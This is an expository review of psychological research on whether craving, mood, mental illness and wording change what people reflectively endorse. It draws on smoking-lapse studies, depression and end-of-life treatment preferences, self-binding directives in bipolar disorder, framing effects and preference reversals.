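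Intentions seem to move more over longer periods. In the German study, smokers' answers about quitting at their first laboratory visit had a correlation of only 0.38 with their average answer over the next three weeks. *Intentions to quit smoking change over short periods of time* (Hughes, Keely and colleagues, 2005) followed 115 American and Swedish smokers for a month without trying to influence them. Smokers randomly assigned to report their intentions four times moved further towards quitting than those who reported them twice. Being asked apparently strengthened their intentions, perhaps because each questionnaire reminded them of reasons they usually ignored. Burdman's account would explain this well. A diary with several surveys a day may therefore make smokers' intentions look firmer than they would be without it.

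All these studies have difficulty measuring craving at its strongest. Rebar and colleagues surveyed smokers after a cigarette, which had just relieved their craving. About half of the surveys in Jones and Schüz's study also came after a cigarette, and the rest came at random moments. Most of the smokers had also not firmly resolved to quit. Only 32 per cent of Rebar and colleagues' participants intended to quit within six months, and a craving can't overturn an endorsement of quitting that a person has not yet made.

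Motivation is an imperfect measure of endorsement. A smoker may be convinced that she should quit but have no motivation left after five failed attempts. In Rebar and colleagues' data, people's end-of-day motivation depended much more on how easy they thought it would be to cut down than on whether smoking had seemed good or bad.

### The hours before a lapse

Smokers who have just quit provide a better test, since they have made a resolution they could abandon. Businelle, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Using Intensive Longitudinal Data Collected via Mobile Phone to Detect Imminent Lapse*, studied 92 people, most of them poor and unemployed, in the first week of an attempt to quit. Their phones prompted them to complete a survey five times a day, and the researchers also asked them to start one themselves if they had an urge to smoke or were about to give in. One item was "I am committed to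 being smoke free." Fifty-two of the participants lapsed that week. The table shows how often surveys recorded a lack of commitment (disagreement with this statement) and three other risks.

| | Within 4 hours of first lapse | Earlier, same people | People who did not lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not committed to being smoke free | 17.3% | 15.1% | 1.0% |
| Urge to smoke | 59.3% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| Stress | 41.1% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
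| With someone who was smoking | 33.6% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

People rejected their commitment in only 17.3 per cent of the surveys from the last few hours before a lapse, compared with 15.1 per cent of those from earlier in the week, a difference of two or three surveys. Weak commitment helped to distinguish the people who lapsed from those who did not, but it did little to predict when a lapse would happen. Stress and being around smokers were much better predictors of the timing. Businelle and colleagues report that commitment was lower before a lapse than at other times, but that comparison includes surveys from people who never lapsed.

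This is the best evidence that endorsement usually stands until shortly before someone gives in. It does not fully support the first account, because urges were not reliably stronger before a lapse than earlier in the week. Four hours is also long enough to miss a change in endorsement, since on Levy's garden path a person can remain sincerely committed until the last few minutes. Other studies add little. *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* (2023) pooled diary research on quitting but included only three results on motivation. In two of them, lapses were more likely when motivation was low, and in the third they were less likely.

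### Reasoning under temptation

Experiments can create the temptation that diaries miss. Nordgren and Chou (2011), in *The Push and Pull of Temptation*, tested whether people think differently about a temptation when they are in a hot state. The Association for Psychological Science's *Want To Resist Temptation?* describes two of their three experiments. In one, 53 smokers rated how pleasurable smoking was, either just after smoking or after abstaining for three hours. They later rated it again under the same conditions, but this time they could also choose between smoking immediately and waiting 40 minutes to earn three euros. The smokers who were craving after abstaining rated smoking as more pleasurable than they had the first time. Those who had just smoked rated it as less pleasurable and were more willing to wait.

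The other experiment measured attention. Forty-nine male students in committed relationships watched either an erotic film or a fashion show, then looked at pictures of attractive women. A week later they did this again, but were told that the women were new students and so might be available. The aroused men looked for longer than they had the first time, while the others looked for less time. Nordgren and Chou concluded that temptation leads people in a cold state to think in ways that support self-control, and people in a hot state to use the same kinds of thinking to support indulgence.

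This is a problem for any simple contrast between impulse and reflection, because the craving smokers were still evaluating cigarettes, only more favourably. A smoker who thinks carefully during a craving about whether to smoke may only find better excuses. Smokers at the height of a craving also often believe it will keep getting worse until they smoke, though most cravings fade without a cigarette. Someone who believes this may judge that she might as well smoke now, even though she values her health as much as she did that morning.

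The smoking experiment comes closest of these studies to showing a judgment shift, but a rating of pleasure is not a judgment about what is best. People may also have given the higher ratings to justify a decision they had already made to give in. The other experiment supports part of Burdman's account, since temptation changed where the men looked, but it did not test whether they had lost sight of their reasons for being faithful.

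### How well the three accounts fit the evidence

The first account has the most support as a description of general commitments. Smokers' intentions to quit vary only moderately from hour to hour, and most smokers who are about to lapse do not renounce their commitment. Judgment shift remains a plausible explanation of the last decision before a lapse, when a smoker may come to approve of one cigarette without giving up her resolution to quit. Good evidence shows that temptation changes how appealing a cigarette seems, but none of these studies measured whether people thought smoking it was the right thing to do.

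Burdman's account is the hardest to test with surveys, because asking about a person's commitment may bring her reasons for it back to mind. A smoker who would not otherwise have thought about quitting for another hour might truthfully tell a researcher that she is committed to it. The high levels of commitment before a lapse therefore fit his account as well as they fit the first. Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by asking smokers to think aloud before they light up, and only afterwards reminding them of their reasons for quitting.

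The accounts could also describe successive stages of the same lapse. A cue might first draw a smoker's attention to the pleasure of a cigarette and away from her reasons for quitting. The cigarette would then seem more appealing, and she might finally find an excuse that convinces her this one is justified. What she endorses would change only at this last stage, and perhaps only until she finished the cigarette.

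## Do mood and mental illness change what people endorse?

If a craving changes a person's judgement, it probably changes her judgement of the thing she craves. A low mood isn't about any one thing, so it could lower her opinion of her job, her marriage and her plans all at once. Everyday moods seem to have little effect of this kind, but severe depression and mania can change what people think is best, even about whether to accept life-saving treatment.

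### Mood and satisfaction with life

How satisfied people say they are with their lives is a rough measure of whether they endorse the way they live. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) tested whether people's answers depend on their current mood. In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, which put them in a matching mood, and then rated their lives in general.

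Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that they ran the experiment in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. Sadness lowered students' ratings of their lives less when they could blame the room for it, and more when they believed the room should have cheered them up. What happy students heard about the room did not affect their ratings.

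Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as information. Someone judging her life implicitly asks herself how she feels about it. If she is gloomy for some other reason, she may take the gloom as a sign that her life is going badly. Once she notices the other reason, she disregards the gloom.

In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students either on the first sunny days of spring or during a spell of rain. Students were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather first. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) puts the difference at 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, or about one standard deviation. By comparison, people who have married in the past year and people who have lost a spouse differ by about 1.5 points.

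The experiment was too small to measure the effect precisely. Its 84 participants were split across two kinds of weather and three versions of the call, or about 14 people per group if the groups were equal. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is about 1.3 points, so the true effect could have been as small as 0.4 points.

Simonsohn describes two much larger tests. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to 90,000 answers in an Australian survey and found practically no effect on life satisfaction. Lucas and Lawless found no effect in a sample of a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. These results are strong evidence against the weather finding but, as Simonsohn acknowledges, not against the theory. Weather has only a tiny effect on mood, and neither test measured mood, so a very bad mood might still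 affect how people judge their lives.

If the theory is right, a little reflection can remove the effect, since students corrected for their mood once they had another explanation for it. But Schwarz and Clore also think people treat their feelings as relevant unless something prompts them to question those feelings. A person thinking over her life alone on a bad evening may have no such prompt. Schwarz and Clore expect specific emotions to affect unrelated judgements less than moods do, because an angry person usually knows what she is angry about. Anger may distort such judgements more after it has faded into irritability and she no longer connects it with its cause.

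### Sadness and cigarettes

Sadness has a clearer effect on what people want. In *Sadness, but not all negative emotions, heightens addictive substance use* (2020), Dorison, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 425 smokers to watch a sad clip of a man losing his wife, a disgusting clip of a man using a filthy toilet, or a neutral clip about making furniture. Participants then wrote about something similar in their own lives. Compared with the neutral clip, sadness raised craving by 0.58 points on an 11-point scale (0.29 standard deviations). Disgust, if anything, lowered it.

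In two further experiments with 760 smokers in total, sad participants were also slightly more impatient when choosing between a few imaginary puffs soon and more puffs later. In the first, they wanted about 8.1 per cent more puffs for each minute of waiting, compared with 6.9 per cent for people in a neutral state. In the last experiment, smokers who had gone at least eight hours without a cigarette chose between real puffs. Of those who then smoked immediately, the sad ones inhaled 30 per cent more smoke per puff. Across all three experiments, the effect on impatience was only 0.17 standard deviations.

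These experiments measured desire rather than endorsement. Participants in the last one had said they did not intend to quit smoking in the next 30 days, so most probably had no resolution for sadness to overturn. In a survey of 10,685 Americans, Dorison and colleagues did find that former smokers who reported more sadness were more likely to be smoking again 10 and 20 years later, but bereavement or unemployment could have caused both the sadness and the relapse.

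### The will to live

Serious illness causes stronger and longer-lasting distress than a film clip can. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day throughout their hospital stay. The median change was less than 10 millimetres, whether the two marks were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 36 over a day, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days. The researchers concluded that the will to live fluctuates substantially in dying patients, which matters for the debate about assisted suicide.

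Noise could explain much of the 12-hour figure, just as it could explain the swings in smokers' attitudes within a day. Suppose a patient's will to live stays the same and her marks stray from it with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. If she marks the line twice a day for two weeks, the median change between consecutive marks will be about 9.5 millimetres, and the largest will average a little over 30. But noise of that size would hardly ever produce a change of 68 millimetres, so some patients' will to live probably did change a great deal over a month.

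More recently, Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, followed 107 palliative-care patients in Portugal and Spain, most of them with cancer. The patients rated their will to live from 0 to 10 once a day for 30 days. The researchers fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings and grouped the patients by its level and slope:

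| Pattern over 30 days | Patients |
|---|---|
| Steadily high | 54% |
| Steadily moderate | 17% |
| Steadily low | 4% |
| Falling | 22% |
| Rising | 3% |

Three-quarters of the patients therefore count as steady, but the study defined "steady" loosely. It allowed a trend of up to a tenth of a point a day, or three points in a month. A straight-line trend can also miss bad days, so a patient who despaired every few days and recovered each time could still count as steady.

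Even a real change in the will to live may not change what a person endorses. A patient may have no wish to go on during a bad night and still think it right to continue treatment. People can also want to live and want to die at the same time. *I live my own life* studied nursing-home residents with an average age of 88. Residents with a stronger will to live generally had a weaker wish to die, but 11 of the 117 residents had moderate or high scores on both. A single scale from weak to strong will to live can't record this ambivalence.

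The patients' circumstances were changing too. In Chochinov and colleagues' study, the best predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and a general sense of well-being. Physical symptoms became more important than psychological ones as death approached, according to Relias Media's *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*. When a patient starts to struggle for breath, her mood worsens, but her remaining life also becomes harder and she learns what that is like. If her will to live then weakens, she may be applying the same values to new facts.

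### Depression and life-sustaining treatment

Researchers studying depression can keep the facts more constant by asking patients about the same imaginary illness before and after their depression is treated. Patients also have to decide what they would accept, which is closer to endorsement than rating how they feel. In *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994) interviewed 43 elderly patients with major depression when they entered a psychiatric unit and again when they left. They asked which treatments the patients would want in their current health and in two imaginary illnesses.

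After treatment, 24 of the 43 patients were in remission, but most patients gave much the same answers as before. The 11 who now wanted clearly more life-sustaining treatment had begun with more severe depression and less hope than the others, and had been more likely to overestimate the risks of medical treatment and underestimate its benefits.

Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, found a broader effect among 22 Australian patients, most of them with moderate depression. They asked about seven treatments, from intravenous fluids to cardiopulmonary resuscitation, in two sudden life-threatening illnesses. Among the 18 patients whose depression improved, the average number of treatments wanted rose from 4.0 to 6.1 when the chance of complete recovery was good. When recovery was uncertain, it rose from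 2.3 to 3.4, which could have been chance. The 12 patients who recovered fully from depression wanted significantly more treatment than before in both illnesses.

The studies differed in ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Ganzini and colleagues | Hooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 43, of whom 81% were men | 22, of whom 18% were men |
| Average time between interviews | 24.5 days | 88.5 days |
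| Test for a change | An individual wanted at least 3 more of 14 treatments, on average | The group wanted significantly more treatments |
| Result | 26% wanted clearly more | Patients who improved wanted 3.2 more of 14, on average |

Ganzini and colleagues' test could miss patients who changed their minds about one or two treatments. But Hooper and colleagues' average increase was large enough to count as a change on that test, so the choice of test cannot fully explain the different results. Wishes may also take longer to recover than mood, as Hooper and colleagues suggest. The longer gap also gave other influences more time to act, since wishes about treatment change over time even without depression. Neither study compared these patients with a similar group whose depression went untreated.

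Other research suggests that depression does not generally make people refuse treatment. *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy* (Lee and Ganzini, 1994) studied depressed medical inpatients over 65. According to a clinical review from MDedge, those with mild or moderate depression did not change their preferences after their depression was treated. The review also cites a study by Garrett and colleagues of more than 2,500 older people with chronic illnesses, in which the depressed patients wanted more treatment than the others. That study compared different people, so it does not show how depression changes any one person's wishes, but it makes a simple rule about depression and treatment preferences unlikely.

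The best-supported conclusion is that severe depression with hopelessness can change what a person endorses, while milder depression often does not. The severe cases are hard to classify as either learning something or only feeling differently. A patient may refuse resuscitation because she thinks it is almost certain to fail, and might accept it if she knew the real odds. Her belief has changed without new evidence. If her estimate returns to normal when her depression lifts, then the depression was affecting what she endorsed by changing what she believed, perhaps without changing what she cared about.

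### A man with a brain stimulator

In bipolar disorder, periods of depression alternate with mania, in which people may be euphoric, reckless and convinced of their own importance. Mania can also have a physical cause that doctors control directly. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) describe a man with Parkinson's disease whose case Leentjens and colleagues first published in 2004. He had an electrical stimulator in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement.

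The stimulation relieved his movement problems but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. As the disease progressed, they could find no setting that avoided both problems. He could live either in a nursing home, clear-minded but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

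According to the usual account, the doctors asked him to choose at a time when the stimulation was not making him manic and he was competent to decide. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward.

He made this choice while he was free of mania, so it is not evidence that mania changed what he endorsed. He approved of living in a state in which he had reason to distrust his own judgement. A person can therefore approve of a state without approving of the decisions they make in it. He could consistently have chosen to be manic and asked someone else to look after his money.

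### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Some people with bipolar disorder make a request of that second kind in a self-binding directive, which they write while well to ask others to override their wishes when they become ill. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes this as consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis. Someone who knows that her manic episodes begin with several nights of little sleep and a burst of spending might ask her doctors to admit her at that point, even if she insists that she has never felt better. The aim is to start treatment before she loses her savings, her job or her life.

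Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Seventy-seven per cent said it was a good idea for a person's care plan to apply even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode, 10 per cent said it was not, and 13 per cent were undecided.

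The researchers also analysed written reasons from 565 of these people. Of the 463 who supported the directives, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One remembered being detained in hospital and wrote that "my views were very different at the time". This is direct testimony, though given in hindsight, that an episode can change a person's considered view of her own treatment and that her view can change back when she recovers.

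The 77 per cent figure probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Respondents also answered only once and were not followed into an episode, so the survey cannot show how many would reject their own directive when it came into force.

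People are also much readier to approve of planning ahead than to do it. The review *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* covers two surveys of people who could make formal plans under the law of England and Wales. Between 11 and 17 per cent had made an advance statement requesting treatment, and between 6 and 10 per cent had made a formal refusal. People making these plans were not asking doctors to override their later objections, so the figures give only a rough idea of how many would write a self-binding directive.

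The main ethical objection is that doctors need to act early for a directive to do much good, but early in an episode a person may still have the capacity to decide about her treatment. If so, enforcing the directive means overruling a competent refusal. Waiting until she has clearly lost capacity avoids this but may allow the harm she wanted to prevent. The objection has less force if she can identify warning signs that have reliably been followed by a severe episode, although their appearance does not prove she has already lost capacity.

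Another objection is that illness does not invalidate what a person says. Forty per cent of the 65 people who rejected self-binding directives said their thinking when unwell was valid. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants countries to abolish involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that the Committee overlooks the many patients who ask for such treatment themselves. That is a good argument against a complete ban, but it does not justify imposing treatment on anyone who has not asked for it.

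Practical worries were even more common. About half of those who rejected the directives, and almost all of those who were undecided, raised problems with writing them or putting them into effect. Mental health laws in some parts of Europe, North America and Australasia now provide for self-binding directives, but Gergel and colleagues say that no model is yet widely accepted as both clinically and legally workable.

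### When mood changes endorsement

Mood seems most likely to change what people endorse when it also changes what they believe. Severely depressed patients misjudged the risks and benefits of treatment, and many people with bipolar disorder say they cannot think clearly during an episode. Ordinary sadness can make a cigarette more attractive without a comparable change in belief, and the weather barely affects mood. But severe illness also brings stronger feelings, so these studies cannot show whether distorted beliefs are the main cause of changes in endorsement. Researchers could test this by correcting a patient's estimate of a treatment's risks and benefits while she is still depressed, then asking again whether she wants it.

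## Does wording change what people endorse, and does thinking it over help?

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgement caused by describing the same options differently. Unlike the effects of craving and depression, it comes from a change in the question rather than in the person answering, so waiting until she is calm won't help.

Thinking it over can make people's answers more consistent, but it may not remove the effect of wording. In experiments, people who see that their answers conflict often revise them, and the revised answers fit together better. But people can resolve a conflict in more than one way, and the way they choose may depend on which wording they saw first. Researchers have rarely tested for this. In the most direct test so far, professional philosophers had a chance to reflect, and the wording affected them as much as before.

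### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another group read how many would die.

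| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that none are: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups were choosing between the same programmes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, preferring a certain gain to a gamble but gambling to avoid a certain loss. The effect violates what *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) calls descriptive invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

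The framing effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 project, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, including the framing effect, which was about 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly half its original size. An effect that size would appear if, for example, 63 per cent of people chose the programme with the certain outcome under one wording and 37 per cent under the other.

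Each person in the original experiment saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 per cent of people (72 minus 22) would have chosen the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. In the example based on the replications, the minimum is 26 per cent. Choosing a programme is also closer to endorsement than bidding for a snack, because people were judging which policy was better and had nothing to gain from it themselves.

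In these people's defence, the two descriptions may not be quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader might suppose that some of them will survive anyway. "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. Someone who read the sentences this way would have a good reason to favour the certain programme only under the first wording. Part of the effect could then come from people understanding the facts differently, and what they endorse would be steadier than it looks.

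### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

That defence does not work for reversals between choosing and pricing, where the same person sees exactly the same bets twice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their expected values, or average winnings over many plays, are almost identical:

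Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.96 − $0.01 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $5.28 − $1.34 = $3.94

A person could reasonably prefer either. But if she would rather have the safe bet, she should not ask for more money to part with the long shot. That is what most people did. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between bets and then, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. These percentages follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report for their three experiments:

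| Experiment | Chose the safe bet: priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Noise would produce some reversals even if people's preferences were perfectly stable. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the answers come from people who truly prefer the safe bet, and that people sometimes report the wrong bet when choosing or when pricing. Assume that each kind of error is equally likely whichever bet they prefer. Let *a* be the proportion of cases in which someone both chose the safe bet and priced it higher, and *d* the proportion in which the long shot came out ahead both times. Let *b* and *c* be the proportions of the two kinds of reversal. It follows that

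*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*)/((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

In the first experiment, *a* was 0.085, *b* was 0.425, *c* was 0.031 and *d* was 0.459, so *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one-half. The results of the other two experiments also imply values above 0.25, so random error of this kind cannot explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. A person pricing a bet starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while those for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below. A person choosing between bets can compare their chances and losses directly. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this account,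 because the difference in possible losses affected only people's choices and the relative size of the prizes affected only their prices. Findings like these led some psychologists to propose that people put their preferences together while answering.

The effect persisted with real money and more careful methods. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They paid people according to their decisions and tried to rule out every ordinary explanation they could think of, but reversals were if anything more common when money was at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that would lose money on average.

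Thinking more carefully about each answer separately does not remove the effect either. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, people considered every choice and every price three times. Before they gave their final answers, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones and urged them to reconsider. When people chose the safe bet, their prices still reversed that preference more than half the time. Each answer seemed right when people looked at it alone, and nothing had yet prompted them to compare their choices with their prices.

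### Defending a view one had rejected

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied moral opinions, which may seem closer than bets to the things people want to be guided by. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether promoting citizens' welfare matters more than protecting their personal integrity. The others rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be free to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

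Participants rated statements on a questionnaire attached to a clipboard, and some of the statements on the first page were then secretly replaced with ones that meant the opposite. The original statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper that covered the reversed ones. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now saw her rating beside a statement that it should. The experimenter asked participants to turn back to the first page, then read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which were now beside reversed statements.

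Participants noticed just under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. Fifty-three per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, counting only cases where all three raters agreed.

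People did have opinions on at least some of these matters. The unnoticed reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals. Having thought about a subject may help, since politically active people noticed more reversals on topical issues than on general principles.

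It is less clear whether anyone's endorsement changed. Participants were looking at what seemed to be their own answer, and the experimenter had just repeated it back to them. Some may have come to believe it. Others may have assumed they'd had a good reason for it a few minutes earlier and tried to reconstruct it. Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end, so they could not observe whether any new opinions lasted. Whether or not opinions changed, a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence that a person held the view before she was asked to explain it. The same caution applies to a smoker who explains why today's cigarette is justified.

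### Consistency and convergence

Suppose a woman reads both versions of the disease problem, favours the certain programme in the first and the gamble in the second, and then realises that both versions describe the same programmes. To be consistent, she has to change one of her answers, so that she favours either the certain programme or the gamble under both wordings. Either change would make her consistent, but we don't yet know whether her final view depends on which version she read first.

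Let *R*(*w*) be the answer a person settles on when she starts from wording *w*. She is consistent if she then gives that answer to every version of the question. Her reflection converges if she would settle on the same answer from either wording, so that *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂). If her first answer depended on the wording and she always changed her other answers to match it, she would be consistent but her reflection would not converge.

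Researchers can measure whether reflection makes people's views consistent by pointing out a conflict and letting them revise. To measure convergence, they have to give similar groups different starting points and see whether the groups reach the same view. They need separate groups because a person can consider a question for the first time only once. Most studies of revision have measured only consistency.

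### What people do when they see a conflict

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people in their third experiment about their reversals. They began by pointing out the inconsistency, became more insistent if the person would not change their answers, and, as a last resort, explained how someone could exploit them. In one transcribed interview, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An opponent could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have lost 150 points, and the opponent could start again.

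Six of the 11 people changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing this argument. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. One participant said he used different "models" for choosing and pricing, that they were sound enough for betting, and that he "wouldn't change them." Most people made their answers consistent when pressed, but the experimenter plainly wanted them to change, so they may not have thought their first answers were wrong.

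A more famous revision involved the statistician Leonard Savage. He had proposed an axiom, or basic rule of rational choice, called the sure-thing principle. It holds that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented him with a pair of choices like these, in which a random draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

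| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice 1: option B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Choice 2: option C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Choice 2: option D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option. Under the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect the decision, and without them the two choices are identical, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. Allais thought it perfectly reasonable to pick A and D, because A offers certain wealth and neither option in the second choice does.

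Savage himself first picked A and D. After thinking it over, he changed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with that remark. The change made his answers consistent, but keeping D and changing A to B would have done so equally well, because his principle required only that the two answers match.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people choices of this type with imaginary prizes. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was tiny, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite a later experiment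 with real money and a larger sample that reached the same result. The arguments changed many people's minds in both directions and left the overall rate of violations about the same.

### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck measured the rules people endorse separately from the choices they make. They told 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, that they could let a rule determine their choices. One rule was transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A participant who accepted this rule and had shown the first two preferences would automatically get A instead of C if that question determined her payment. If she rejected the rule, she made the choice herself. This comes unusually close to measuring reflective endorsement, because participants were deciding what they wanted to guide their choices.

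About 85 per cent of participants accepted each of the six standard rules. Only about 10 per cent accepted the rules' deliberately absurd opposites, such as choosing C over A after preferring A to B and B to C. So people were not merely agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered.

Participants then chose between lotteries in 33 questions, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck took from earlier studies because they tend to make people break the rules. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30 per cent of the relevant questions, compared with 24 per cent for those who had rejected it, a difference that could be chance. Like many smokers, participants often failed to do what they endorsed, even though no craving was involved.

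Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47 per cent of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13 per cent they gave up the rule and kept their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in that 47 per cent of cases as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

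In 37 per cent of cases, people left the conflict in place. They may have been tired of the task or not understood the explanation. Or they may have seen the rule as a good general guide that, like a resolution, has unstated exceptions, in which case there was no real inconsistency for reflection to remove.

People might also have revised their choices only because a screen told them about a conflict. But when they settled a conflict by either changing their choices or giving up the rule, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time if the rule was a standard one and 36 per cent if it was absurd. This suggests that they cared which rule they were following.

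However, when Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time, they found a clear difference for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule says that someone who orders fish from a menu of fish, chicken and soup should still order fish if the soup runs out. They then tested this rule on 451 new participants and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller.

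Their failure to find a difference for the other four rules is weak evidence that none exists, because so few people accepted an absurd rule that each comparison was small. For example, only about ten people accepted the opposite of the rule that one should take a lottery with better chances of every higher prize. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the more complicated rules may be harder to apply, so people cannot see that they have broken them even when someone points it out.

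The evidence is more troubling for the independence axiom, the rule that Allais's choices break. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied it separately in an online experiment, where 75 per cent of people accepted it and 25 per cent accepted its opposite. According to Bayle and colleagues, when people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. Those who accepted the opposite may have been confused. Still, we can learn little about which rule people endorse from a procedure that makes them equally likely to conform to either.

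Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure to measure how much risk people want to take. They suspect that people's first answers, which they call "untutored", partly reflect mistakes. They asked 596 Cornell students about imaginary retirement investments, showed the students which of their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility theory, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices fitted nearly all the axioms better.

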